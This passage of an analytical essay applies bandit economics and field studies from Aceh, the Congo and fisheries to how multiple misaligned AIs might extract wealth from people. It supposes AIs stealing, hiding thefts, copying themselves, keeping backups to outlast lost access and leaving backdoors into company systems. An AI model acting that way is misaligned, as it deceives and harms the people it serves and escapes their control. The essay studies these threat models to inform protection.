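The clearest case is good security, which may stop AIs before they reach the revenue peak. Suppose security limits AIs to 30% of output. A lone AI would like to take half, so it takes the full 30%. Ten AIs that can each reach 3% also take 30% in total, so splitting the same ability to steal among more AIs makes no difference. Adding AIs that can get into new places would still make things worse, but that would be because more output was within reach, not because rivalry had removed a reason for restraint.

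This probably describes the present better than the table does. Today's agents are far from able to take half of what people produce, so even a lone AI wouldn't be holding back for Olson's reason. The number of rivals matters only once AIs can take more than a lone one would want to.

The result also depends on how much less people produce as AIs take a larger share. Suppose that people have to keep working to eat, so that output falls by only a third when AIs take 80% of it.[^1] A lone AI would then take 80%, and five rivals would together take 95%. Output would be 0.67 under the lone AI and 0.47 under the five, a much smaller difference than in the first table. But people would be left with 0.13 under the lone AI and only 0.02 under the five. The economy would still be in fair shape for the AIs, but rivalry would be disastrous for people, who would lose most of the little that a lone AI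 would have left them.

When the response is three times as strong as in the first model, a lone AI takes 25%, while five rivals together take about 62%. Having one taker rather than several protects people the most in this case.

The equations stop being realistic, though, when the AIs take nearly everything. Nobody could live on a few percent of what they now produce, and an economy might collapse suddenly once people had too little food or the grid had too few repair crews. That risk could restrain the AIs, because one that took enough to trigger a collapse would lose everything, as would the others.

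*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models an edge of this sort. Several greedy groups draw on a resource that another, more responsible group helps to restore. As in the toy model, each greedy group's payoff is its own extraction multiplied by what remains of the resource. If the greedy groups together extract faster than the responsible group can restore, the resource collapses. Vahmian and Paarporn find that the resource gets worse as more greedy groups join, but that in some conditions it survives however many there are, with the groups extracting up to the edge but not past it.

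It would be risky to rely on this. Vahmian and Paarporn assume that every group knows where the edge is and can see how much the others are extracting, and that at the edge itself the resource settles at the best level it could. Collapse also remains an equilibrium in their model, because if the others are already extracting too much, no single group can save the resource by stopping. AIs hiding their thefts from people would probably also hide them from each other, so each would have to guess how close the economy was to failing.

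Finally, a single misaligned AI could start out as one taker among many, because people already pay taxes and lose money to human criminals. If a government took 30% and kept its rate fixed, a lone AI's best share in the toy model would be 35%. The total would then be 65%, nearly as much as two AIs would take. The comparison is a little unfair to governments, which spend much of their revenue on things that raise output. Still, the AI would have Olson's full reason for restraint only if it could get rid of the other takers.

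[^1]: Here output is (1 − *T*) raised to the power *e*, with *e* = 0.25. The total take is then *n*/(*n* + *e*). The first model has *e* = 1, and the example of a strong response has *e* = 3.

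## What does the record of human predators show?

Feng and White Wolf differed both in how many rivals they had and in how long they expected to stay, and in most historical cases these two factors change together. A civil war, for example, usually adds armed groups and makes each one less sure of keeping what it holds. A few studies come closer to separating the two factors.

### Do more takers take more?

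The best evidence on how the number of predators matters comes from truck drivers in Indonesia. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, sent surveyors along on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh. The surveyors saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. Bribes and protection money came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost. At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Officers rarely accused drivers of breaking a rule, but a driver who refused to pay risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket.

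A driver had to get past every checkpoint, so the officers were like separate agencies that each control a required permit. In August 2005 a peace agreement ended Aceh's civil war, and the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province. During the study, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh on the road from Meulaboh to Medan fell from about 31 per trip to fewer than three. The rest of the road runs through North Sumatra, where the troops and about a dozen checkpoints remained. Any change in bribes there was therefore probably due to the removal of checkpoints in Aceh.

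Estimates vary with the method, but when drivers in North Sumatra could expect 10% fewer checkpoints on the whole route, the average bribe at those that remained was roughly 6 to 9% higher. Drivers reported stopping at an average of 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal and 18 after it. Olken and Barron calculate that this 80% cut reduced total payments at checkpoints by only 51% under their lowest estimate of how much the remaining officers raised their prices, and by about 29% under their highest.

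So more takers probably did take more, though less than in proportion to their number. In the toy model, 90 officers each setting his own bribe would together take close to the most that drivers could bear, and removing 72 of them would lower the total by only 4%. The real officers asked for far less than drivers could bear. Olken and Barron call the low bribes a puzzle, but one possible reason they mention is that high bribes might provoke a political backlash that closes every checkpoint. Something like this happened on a small scale after they presented early results at a press conference in April 2006. The provincial newspaper led with the story for four days, and about two weeks later the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter.

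Public tolerance may therefore be a commons too. A commander who controlled every checkpoint would suffer all the losses from a crackdown he provoked, while a single officer suffers very little of them. Rival AIs would be in the officers' position if a theft by one led people to restrict them all.

It isn't certain that the officers acted independently. If one commander had set a total price for the road, the remaining checkpoints would have raised their bribes just enough to replace the lost revenue, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. Comparing districts gives a clearer answer, because a district with 10% fewer checkpoints collected about 6 or 7% less from each truck, whereas a district commander aiming for a fixed total would have collected the same amount.

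A more serious limit for Olson's purposes is that the study doesn't measure how much trade the province lost. Surveyors on the trucks could record what drivers paid, which shows how the amount collected changed, but they couldn't count the trips that bribes discouraged.

The officers' position on the road mattered as well. Bribes on the Meulaboh road rose by about 16% between the start of a trip and its end, though this pattern didn't appear on the Banda Aceh road. Near the end of a trip, the driver had already paid most of the other officers, so the remaining ones could bargain over more of the trip's value. For the same reason, an AI that controlled the last step in a chain of production, such as delivery or payment, might be able to take more than the AIs before it.

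For whole countries, the argument about the number of predators rests more on theory. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) models an economy with weak institutions in which several powerful groups use the government's budget to draw on the same capital. The economy grows slowly, and a windfall such as a rise in export prices can slow it further, because the groups increase their take by more than the windfall. This might explain why resource-rich countries tend to grow slowly, the puzzle that opens *Power, Growth, and the Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1996). But such countries differ from others in many ways, so the pattern is only weak evidence for the model.

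The 1999 model also implies, contrary to Olson, that the economy grows faster when power is spread more widely. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that capital in the common stock earns 10% a year and that each group can move money to a private hoard that earns 4%. A group will leave money in the common stock only if it still earns at least 4% there after the other groups have taken from it. With two groups, this condition is just met when each takes 6% of the stock a year. With four, each takes only 2%, because any group's three rivals then take 6% between them, and the total taken falls from 12% to 8%.

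| Number of groups | Each takes | Together they take | Growth of the common stock | Growth if the stock earns 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 12% | −2% | −4% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 1% | 7% | 3% | 2.7% |

A group with no rivals would have no reason to move money from a stock that earns 10% to a hoard that earns 4%. So in this example, adding a second group does great harm, and adding more groups undoes some of it.

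That reversal probably deserves little weight. It requires each group to take exactly the amount that leaves the others indifferent between the common stock and their hoards, and there is no obvious reason they would settle on that amount. The private hoards are more relevant to AI, because they suggest that rivals might build up their own equipment even where the same resources would produce more in the human economy. In the 1996 paper, windfalls have their perverse effect only if the groups are fairly willing to shift their spending between years, as a paperclip maker would be.

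### Do settled bandits take less?

The clearest test of whether bandits plunder less when they expect to stay longer comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) studied the FDLR, an armed group that grew out of the forces that carried out the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The group was notoriously brutal and had weak ties to Congolese villagers, so if it held back, kindness is an unlikely explanation.

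By 2009 the FDLR controlled almost all of Basile, a chiefdom about the size of Rhode Island, where it collected taxes and ran courts. In 2007 and 2008 it made an average of $500 a year per surveyed village from its poll tax and about $83 from pillage. From March 2009, some 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove it out of most of the villages, but they couldn't destroy it or guard the villages well. The fighters regrouped in a nearby forest and came back to raid the people they had been taxing. Pillages generally happen at night and last 30 to 60 minutes, and the attackers often force villagers to carry the loot. Pillaging by the FDLR rose by 350% in the villages it had been driven out of and did not change elsewhere in the sample.

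Former members of armed groups gave much the same explanation for this as Olson would have. One told the researchers that when fighters know they are about to lose a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible." Henn and colleagues also looked for signs of retaliation by the FDLR, fighting with the army, or a countrywide change in the group's strategy, and concluded that none of these explained the rise.

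This is good evidence that an armed group can switch from taxing people to plundering them, but it comes from one group and one operation. The sample has only 36 yearly observations of Basile's villages for the two years before the attack. Besides changing how long the fighters expected to stay, the operation took away their main income, and they may have needed food urgently. They could also no longer keep others out, so whatever they left behind might go to the Congolese army. Each of these changes would have encouraged pillage, and a single event can't show how much each contributed.

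The state's method also seems to have mattered. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that plunder didn't follow where the state negotiated with rebels. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and prompted new rebel groups to form. Half-measures against a misaligned AI could carry a similar risk. If people cut off its steady income but left it able to break into their systems, it would lose its reason for restraint.

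Villagers did not necessarily do well under a settled bandit. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied how they fared across 239 villages and 411 mining sites in the same region. His team reconstructed each village's history since 1995, mostly from residents' memories. He then used two jumps in mineral prices to see when armed groups settled.

In 2000, demand from the makers of the PlayStation 2 helped push the price of coltan, a mineral used in the console, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out of the mines in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. Armed groups settled at the mines, taxed the sacks on the way out and provided protection. Gold is harder to tax at the mine, because a miner produces only a few grams a day and can easily hide it. When the price of gold rose sharply after 2006, the armed groups settled in the villages where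 miners' families lived and spent their money, charged miners for permits to work and taxed the food markets.

Both cases fit Olson's claim that a bandit settles down when regular taxation pays. But settling was violent. As groups fought over the mines in 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points. More valuable resources also didn't always lead to better government. When the coltan price rose, groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in nearby villages, apparently to focus more on the mines.

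To measure how households fared, Sánchez de la Sierra combined their purchases of cattle with the number of weddings and new arrivals in the village. The results depended on who had settled there:

| Who controlled the village | Share of cases | How often households saw it as legitimate | Welfare compared with having no settled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | No clear difference |
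| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | Higher |
| Congolese army units running their own rackets | 26% | 69% | Higher |
| Outside groups, including the FDLR | 37% | 17% | No clear difference |

Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to the groups' goals, arguing that militias and the army cared somewhat about the population's welfare and outside groups did not. If he is right, the outside groups are the closest match for misaligned AIs. They provided security at the mines about as often as the militias did, but households gained nothing measurable, which suggests that a settled bandit may raise output and keep the whole increase.

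The explanation based on goals isn't entirely convincing, though. Village militias had the closest ties to residents but made no clear difference. The gains came from regional militias, which few households considered legitimate. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that village militias were too weak to protect people. If so, strength may matter as much as good intentions. The result for outside groups is also somewhat fragile. In one version of the analysis they raised welfare, but the effect disappeared over a shorter period.

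He also compares villages that had a settled group with villages that had none. For rival AIs, a more relevant comparison would be between villages with one settled group and villages where several groups were all taxing the same people.

### What if the takers can move on?

*Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies Olson's phrase "roving bandits" to fishing fleets. *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries*, a summary from the University of Maine, the university of two of the researchers, describes boats that travel long distances to fish in open waters. The crews have no connection to the place and so no incentive to conserve its fish. When one stock runs out, they can go to the next.

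Regulators often can't keep up. Researchers excerpted in the blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) warn that a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem, so the rules have to be in place before the stock is at risk. They recommend giving individuals or communities rights over particular resources, which would turn some of the roving bandits into stationary ones, or at least give local people a reason to keep them out.

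The fleets illustrate Olson's argument, but they don't show whether the number of boats or their mobility matters more, since the boats are both numerous and mobile. Even a single fleet might strip a fishing ground if it had nine others to visit afterwards. Limiting the number of boats doesn't necessarily help. Maine restricts entry to its sea urchin fishery, but the licence holders still share the same ledges, so anyone who leaves urchins to grow may lose them to somebody else.

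Whether AIs would behave like these fleets depends on how much of the economy each of them needs. An AI that relied on the whole world's chip industry would have no other to move to if it ruined that one. But an AI that lived off fraud could move from one company to the next, as a fleet moves between fishing grounds, and several such AIs might ruin many companies before any of them ran short of victims.

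### A sole ruler who plundered

The Congo Free State is a much harder case for Olson. King Leopold II of Belgium held this enormous territory as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and other powers had recognised his claim during the partition of Africa. After his forces defeated the slave traders in the east, he had no serious rival in the territory. His officials and the companies he licensed demanded wild rubber from villages as a tax, which they enforced by taking hostages, burning houses and killing people who delivered too little. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the death toll is very uncertain, but many estimates run into the millions.

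One possible reply is that Leopold had limited time. Rubber plantations in Asia were going to undercut wild rubber within a couple of decades, so he had reason to sell as much as he could before then. He was like Olson's ruler with a few years left, even though no other bandit was about to replace him.

His agents also had much shorter time horizons than he did. Many came for a few years, earned bonuses for the rubber they collected and went home. A depopulated district was a loss to the king but not to an agent who had already left. Although the king alone owned the territory, many of the people exploiting it had little reason to preserve it. A single AI could have the same problem if it rewarded its copies for results without penalizing them for the damage they did.

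But these excuses don't explain all of the failure. Leopold's men could demand more rubber without villagers producing less, because they held families hostage until the rubber came in. Food crops suffered because people had no time to tend them, but Leopold profited from rubber exports, which made up a small part of what the Congolese needed to live. Force could keep those exports up for years while everything else collapsed.

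A lack of rivals therefore protects people only if the sole taker needs a broad range of what they produce and those people can withhold it. An AI that needed only electricity and chips might care as little about farms and schools as Leopold did.

### Speed, copying and reach

Distance protected some of the people in these studies. The average Congolese mine was a ten-hour walk from its village, and the coltan boom drew armed groups mainly to mines near airstrips. None of the FDLR's villages in Basile had a road. Remote places were hard for the state to reach, which probably helped a single group hold them securely. Distance matters much less on computer networks, so the Congolese evidence may be most relevant to an AI that controls a territory or a government. AIs that break into companies over the internet have more in common with the officers in Aceh.

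Weight also limited how much raiders could take. A former fighter explained that in a 30-minute raid, raiders have to leave behind heavy goods such as cows and beans. Bank balances weigh nothing, so an AI that switched from steady theft to plunder might take far more in a single raid. Banks can sometimes reverse a transfer, though, while villagers had no way to recover stolen food. Factories and power lines would also be much harder to carry off than money, and an AI that needed their output would have to leave them running.

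Copying could change the number of takers quickly. Aceh's checkpoints closed because the government had withdrawn the people who staffed them. An AI with enough computing power could staff ninety checkpoints with copies of itself in an afternoon. If each copy acted for itself, there would be ninety takers instead of one.

Copies could also let an AI survive after losing control of a company it exploits. The FDLR survived the 2009 operation as an organisation, but it stopped treating Basile's villages as a source of future taxes. Similarly, an AI with backups in twenty countries might expect to exist for centuries but to lose access to a particular company within a week, in which case its patience would not protect that company from plunder.

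The Aceh officers had months to adjust their bribes, and overfishing often takes years to empty a fish stock. AIs might do the equivalent in hours, before a regulator noticed the first theft. They might also notice each other's thefts sooner than human bandits could. We can learn little from the human cases about which of these two differences would matter more.

The most worrying difference may be that AI systems could see more of what there is to take than human predators can. Congolese miners kept some of their gold by hiding it, and armed groups had to build tax offices to get at the money later. An AI with access to a company's accounts, messages and stock records would find very little hidden, so most of what people produce would be as exposed as coltan, an ore too bulky for miners to hide easily.

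## When does competition among AIs protect people instead?

Thompson accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. His AIs are misaligned, want resources and are much stronger than people. But if people can leave, an AI that takes too much from them loses them to a competitor. He thinks people would do better among competing AIs they can leave than under one dominant AI, which is the opposite of Olson's ranking.

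### Punishing a thief

In the mildest of Thompson's four games, a government can still punish the AI. The AI wants zinc and can buy or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. They do this only if it leaves them better off than letting the AI keep the zinc. When it does, the AI expects to be punished, so it buys.

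The number of AIs could matter even here, although Thompson doesn't discuss it. Suppose it costs $1 million to punish an AI. Then it is worth punishing a single AI that steals $10 million, but not a hundred AIs that steal $100,000 each, though people lose just as much. A real government might still punish a few of them to deter the rest, but a game with only one theft leaves out this possibility.

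### Fleeing from a thief

In the next game, the AIs are too strong to punish. Each AI has its own area and can't take from its equally strong neighbours. Every period it can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people would rather stay. People see what it did and then decide whether to move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. Thompson assumes that people leave for good if the AI steals everything.

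The AI gets *S* in a period when it steals, *T* when it skims, *s* in each period after people have fled, and *E* when it trades. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, so the AI never trades. People like trade best, then being skimmed, then living under the rival, and repeated theft least.

Here is an example with made-up figures, in millions of dollars a year:

| What happens | AI gets in year 1 | AI gets each later year | People lose in year 1 | People lose each later year |
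|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skims, people stay | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI steals, people flee | 100 | 20 | 100 | 55 |
| AI steals, people stay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

People who have been robbed will flee, because losing 55 a year is better than losing 100. The AI therefore has to compare the first two rows. If *δ* is its discount factor, skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Skimming is at least as good when:

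*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the income the AI loses next year because of flight, discounted to today. The right side is the extra income from stealing today. In the example, 80*δ* has to be at least 60, so the AI skims if *δ* is 0.75 or more. At 0.9, skimming is worth 400 and stealing 280, while at 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing 120. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough to skim.

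This protection could fail if few people can leave. The AI might then still get 35 a year after robbing them, and by the formula *δ* would have to be at least 0.92 for the protection to hold.

Fierce competition can also make a sudden robbery more tempting. If rivals force the AI to skim only 25, the patience threshold rises to 0.94, because an AI that earns little from behaving well has little to lose by stealing. So people can't count on both a very small take and safety from a sudden robbery unless the AIs are very patient.

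### Does the model show that rivals are better than one?

If people have nowhere to go, the AIs collude, or one AI is far stronger than the rest, Thompson's model becomes Olson's, and the dominant AI taxes people. It might even commit to capping its share, since people would make more zinc if they trusted the cap. The condition for taxing rather than stealing is the same formula, but *s* is now what the AI can take from people who have lost the incentive to work.

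When the AI is patient, the two games also give people the same payoff. Thompson uses one symbol for what people lose to skimming and to taxation, and he doesn't calculate the size of either loss. If the symbol stands for a smaller amount when people can flee, he has assumed rather than shown that competition reduces what AIs take.

The games do differ when the AI is impatient. People who can flee are robbed once and then live under the rival, losing 55 a year in the example, while people who are trapped lose everything every year. Having rivals helps people in this case, but that doesn't mean rivals generally take less.

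Competition could plausibly protect people because an AI that wants them to stay can't take so much that they'd prefer its rival, while a dominant AI has no such limit. But the limit only helps if it is lower than the share a dominant AI would choose to take anyway, and that depends on how the rival treats newcomers and how hard it is to move.

Olson and Thompson can both be right, because Olson's competing thieves take from the same people and Thompson's don't. Grossman's *Make us a king* models a case closer to Olson's, in which people choose whether to produce or to prey on producers. If predation is effective enough, everyone, including the would-be predators, does better with a king who secures producers' claims to their output, even though the king only tries to maximise a ruling elite's consumption. If the same holds for AIs that take from the same people, a single ruler would become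 more attractive as AIs got better at stealing.

### Shopping for a government

Thompson traces the logic of flight to *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), a paper about suburbs. Tiebout asked how a government could learn what people want from public services when they have a reason to understate it and let others pay. He answered that people reveal their preferences by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a town that spends a lot on them, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course.

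Each government in this model offers a fixed package of services and taxes, and people choose among the packages. None of the governments is predatory, but later economists extended the idea to greedier officials. In the version given in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024), competition drives out local planners who seek excessive political rents, just as it drives out firms that seek excessive profits.

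Tiebout's model explicitly assumes that people move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from and live on dividends, so they needn't worry about finding work. It also assumes that one community's services don't affect its neighbours. Bet On It's *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model* lists similar conditions, namely many residents, many localities and low switching costs.

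*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* argues, using a survey of more than 500 households, that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. This would help Thompson's case, since only some people would need to be ready to move.

But it works only if people who move and people who stay get the same terms. A town usually can't charge a family more just because its children are settled at school and it is unlikely to move. An AI that could read people's messages and accounts might be able to identify fairly accurately who could leave, so it could take a little from those people and almost everything from everyone else.

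Even among ordinary governments, competition doesn't always produce better results. Calabrese, Epple and Romano find that centralisation is frequently more efficient when local governments rely on property taxes, because poorer households crowd into richer communities and avoid tax by consuming little housing. This finding concerns efficiency rather than plunder, so it offers little direct evidence about AI, but it makes it harder to assume that competition between jurisdictions is safe by default.

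### What if the rivals are just as greedy?

Fleeing to a rival AI helps people in Thompson's game because the rival steals less from them than the AI they left. In a footnote, he suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing, though he doesn't explain why that advantage would make it steal less. More importantly, the rival never makes a choice in the game, so Thompson is assuming that it steals less.

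But if every rival AI would take everything from newcomers, people have no reason to move, and each AI can treat its own people as a single dominant AI would. It may still hold back because people produce less when they are robbed, but competition gives them no extra protection.

Equally greedy rivals might behave better than this if they are patient. Suppose two AIs in the toy model have separate areas. Each starts by taking half, as a lone AI would, which leaves 0.25 for the AI and 0.25 for its people. If one AI cuts its take to 40%, its people keep 0.36, so the other AI's people have a reason to move there. If they all move, the AI that cut its take collects 0.48, nearly twice what it had. The other AI can then win people back by taking 30%, and the two can keep undercutting each other. Greed therefore doesn't defeat Thompson's argument, just as it doesn't stop shops from cutting prices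 to get customers.

But an AI can change its rate after people arrive. They would have to pay to move again if they left, so the AI can raise its take by roughly that cost. If its rival does the same, both can keep raising their rates until they reach the rate a dominant AI would choose. The landlord in Leeson's *Anarchy, Monopoly, and Predation*, who extorts his tenants despite their contracts, has a similar advantage. People who foresee this may not move for a promise of 30%, unless the AI has a reputation that it would lose by breaking its word.

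An area with good terms could also fill up. One of Tiebout's examples is a town whose beach is big enough for only 13,000 residents, so others who would like to live there have to accept a worse substitute. If one AI was unusually mild, perhaps because it wanted little zinc, its area might have enough land and electricity for only some of the people who wanted to live there. Once it was full, the other AIs would have less reason to match its terms.

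### What if moving doesn't put people out of reach?

The argument so far depends on an AI losing access to people who leave its area. Suppose it can still steal part of what they produce elsewhere. In the original example, flight cuts its yearly income from theft from 100 to 20, so 80 has moved away. If it can still get a tenth of that 80, it has 28 a year after robbing people, and the patience it needs to choose skimming rises from 0.75 to 0.83. If it can get a quarter, it has 40 a year, the same as it would earn by skimming, so it prefers to steal now however patient it is.

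This assumes that people who move produce as much as before and that the new AI doesn't protect them. If it could protect them, the areas would be exclusive again, with losses that depend on how AIs compete for territory. Even so, the argument can fail well before every AI can reach everyone.

If other AIs can also take what the local AI leaves, the situation is the same as in the fish war, and adding rivals makes the plunder worse.

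Tiebout saw a version of this problem. A town suffers if the next town has poor law enforcement, and he thought some form of integration might be the answer where such spillovers were large enough. For AIs with overlapping claims, the theory behind Thompson's case for competition would therefore point towards a single authority, which people would prefer to be a human government.

Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that a boycott can restrain a stronger party that stays put when the weaker one can move. If the strong can travel and the weak can't, refusing to deal with a thief doesn't stop him from coming back. An AI that controls a mine or a government looks somewhat like the stationary party, but one that can copy itself onto computers anywhere looks more like a traveller stealing from a factory that can't move.

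### What would leaving involve?

Most people could leave an AI without moving house. A company might switch to another AI supplier, for instance. This could work well if the AI was taking money through the service it provided, such as by padding bills, because it would lose that income along with the contract. Switching is much less useful against intruders. Hugging Face could not have kept OpenAI's agents out by changing its AI supplier, because they hadn't got in as its supplier.

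Switching may also be expensive, because a replacement for an AI that runs a company's accounts and orders would have to learn how the company works. If the old system had left itself a way back in, the company would pay to switch and still not be rid of it.

People can move money across a border in seconds, but almost all other assets are hard to move, and some, like power stations, have to stay where they are. However, an AI may be able to reach the new bank as easily as the old one. Moving may therefore help least with the assets that are easiest to move, unless the new place has much better security.

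A firm could also go offline, even if there were no milder AI to flee to. It could keep paper records, disconnect its machines and take payment in cash. It would produce less, but every AI that depended on the network would lose access to the firm at once.

In the toy model, being able to disconnect is worth more to people when many AIs are stealing from them than when only one is. Count what people would make without any theft as 1, and suppose those who disconnect can make and keep 0.20. Five rivals with access to the same output leave people only 0.03, so people would disconnect. If the AIs foresaw this, they would have a reason to limit their joint take to about 55% of output instead of 83%, because at 55% people do equally well by staying connected. A lone AI already leaves people 0.25, so the option to disconnect wouldn't change how much it took.

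The AIs could still misjudge how much people would tolerate, but people would keep their 0.20 even then, which is a better guarantee than any promise from a rival AI. The figure of one fifth is questionable, though. A farm might manage offline for a season, but a chip factory or a large city's food supply probably couldn't, and an AI with robots or control of the police could reach people who had disconnected.

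### Refusing to produce without payment

In Thompson's last game, an AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no future income to protect and seemingly no reason to leave them anything. But people move first, and they can limit what there is to steal by producing only what they need to live on, for example by leaving zinc unmined.

If people produce a large surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only for subsistence, the AI can steal the little there is, ignore them and use its resources elsewhere, or pay now for zinc that they promise to make later. Thompson shows that people will keep the promise. The AI pays if its discount factor is at least *I*/*E*, where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and *E* is what it gains from trade. For example, if *I* is 30 and *E* is 50, the discount factor has to be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay at subsistence.

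The payoffs don't clearly support Thompson's ranking of this world as the worst for people. When the AI is patient enough, people sell their zinc and get the same payoff as when a government can punish theft. In the games with flight or a dominant AI, even a patient AI takes from people without paying.

The game comes from nineteenth-century trade in west central Africa, which Leeson studied using reports by about twenty European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could usually overpower a village. Villagers kept small stocks and left the rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid for it. The traders then waited months or even years for delivery. By the end of the century, legitimate exports from Angola alone were worth nearly $4 million a year.

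The method worked only for goods that villagers could hold back. Caravans could seize livestock, or people to sell as slaves, without waiting for anyone to produce them. Credit appears rarely in records from the first half of the century but often in those from the second, as the slave trade declined. Leeson takes this timing as support for his explanation, though travellers' reports are a patchy record of how often people used credit.

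Villages that couldn't keep their stocks low demanded tribute from caravans that wanted to trade. Leeson interprets this as a charge on peaceful traders to cover losses to violent ones. If one caravan in five plundered a village and took goods worth 100, the village would need 25 from each of the other four to break even. The peaceful caravans would pay only as long as trade, after tribute, was worth more to them than plunder. People might charge AIs in a similar way, and each additional AI that wanted to trade would then help cover the losses to AIs that plundered.

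Leeson also gives the best historical hint that rivalry among stronger parties can help the weaker one, even when several of them can reach the same people. A caravan with a monopoly could have left villagers barely better off than they were without trade. Yet one traveller complained that villagers with plenty of cloth would sell his party nothing, or asked more than it could afford. Caravans were competing for goods that villagers had not yet handed over. One man's complaint is weak evidence, but it supports the idea that competition helps people who can withhold what the AIs want.

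Withholding would be harder in a modern economy. Feeding and heating billions of people, even at subsistence level, requires warehouses, power stations and a lot of machinery, all of which already exist. An AI with one chance to steal could take those, or at least the money and computing power used to run them.

### Would an AI pay for goods that another could seize?

Thompson suggests that an AI might get only one chance to steal because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. But his solution requires the AI to pay now and collect later, and by then another of those AIs may have taken the zinc. He doesn't ask whether the first AI would still pay, so what follows is an addition to his model.

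Suppose an AI can pay people 50 today for zinc that will be worth 100 to it next year, or ignore them and get 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's zinc is worth 90 today, so paying leaves the AI with 40, which is more than 30, and it pays. If there is a 20% chance that somebody else seizes the zinc, the expected value drops to 72. Paying then leaves the AI with only 22, so it ignores people. It stops preferring to pay once the risk passes about 11%.

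A smaller payment could keep the deal worthwhile for the AI. If people accept 30, the AI can tolerate a risk of up to a third that other AIs will steal the goods. But the threat of theft then lowers people's pay, and they won't do the extra work unless the pay makes up for the effort. Each AI would also rather seize goods that a rival has paid for than pay for any itself. If they all wait for another to pay, people stay at subsistence.

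Leeson thought one caravan was unlikely to seize goods owed to another, for two reasons. The thieves would have needed to know when the goods were ready but not yet collected. The caravan that had paid also had a reason to protect its debtors and punish anyone who robbed them. His example of punishment is three caravans that were plundered after chiefs and traders decided they had been cheated in business. This shows that traders could retaliate, but not that they did so to defend villagers.

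The first reason is weaker for AIs, because an AI that can read a company's order book knows when a shipment is due. The second might still apply if the AI that paid was strong enough to guard the goods, but an AI with only a weak claim to the zinc probably wouldn't be strong enough.

Payment in advance seems more promising for things that a third AI can't easily take. Nobody can take a completed repair to a data centre and use it elsewhere, although a rival might try to take over the data centre itself. Electricity delivered straight to the buyer's machines is also harder to take than zinc in a warehouse.

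People are also safer when an AI pays them in goods they can use up quickly. The caravans paid in goods such as tobacco, alcohol and cloth, which villagers soon used up, so nobody could easily steal the payment back. Money in a bank account would be less safe, since any AI able to break into the bank could take it, including the one that had just paid. People would do better to ask for food, medicine or fuel and use it before starting work.

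## What changes if each AI expects to be replaced or beaten to the prize?

A rival can seize zinc that another AI has already paid for, as well as the savings, machines and computing power that the other AI has left alone so that people will keep producing. An AI that holds back does so to benefit later, and it gains nothing from this if somebody else takes those assets first. So rivalry can shorten the planning horizon of even a very patient AI.

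### Why patience may not be enough

Here is a toy version with made-up figures. An AI that holds back collects *T* each year. An AI that seizes everything collects *S* once, and then nothing is left for anyone. Let *δ* be the AI's discount factor and *q* the chance that a rival seizes everything before next year. Next year's take is then worth only *δ*(1 − *q*) times this year's, so holding back forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)). That is at least *S* when:

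*δ*(1 − *q*) ≥ 1 − *T*/*S*

Without rivals, this is Thompson's condition for skimming, in the case where a thief gets nothing more after the first theft.

Suppose holding back brings in 40 a year, seizing everything brings in 100, and *δ* is 0.99, so the right side is 0.6. Suppose also that each rival independently has a 10% chance each year of seizing everything.

| Number of AIs | Chance that no rival seizes everything this year | *δ*(1 − *q*) | Value of holding back (seizing is worth 100) |
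|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.99 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.89 | 367 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.80 | 202 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.65 | 114 |
| 6 | 59% | 0.58 | 96 |

Restraint is worthwhile with five AIs but not with six. More patience wouldn't change the result for six, because valuing next year's take more doesn't make it any more likely to be there. Even an AI that valued next year exactly as much as this year would reach only 0.59.

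The example favors restraint by assuming that each AI collects 40 a year however many rivals it has. If the AIs shared 40 a year between them, restraint would already fail with three. Each would collect about 13 a year, which is worth 67 in total given the risk that a rival could end it at any time.

Whether AIs hold back depends heavily on how much one can seize at once. If most of what people could provide is work they haven't done yet, seizing everything might bring in only 50. Up to sixteen AIs would then still hold back, if each again collected 40 a year.

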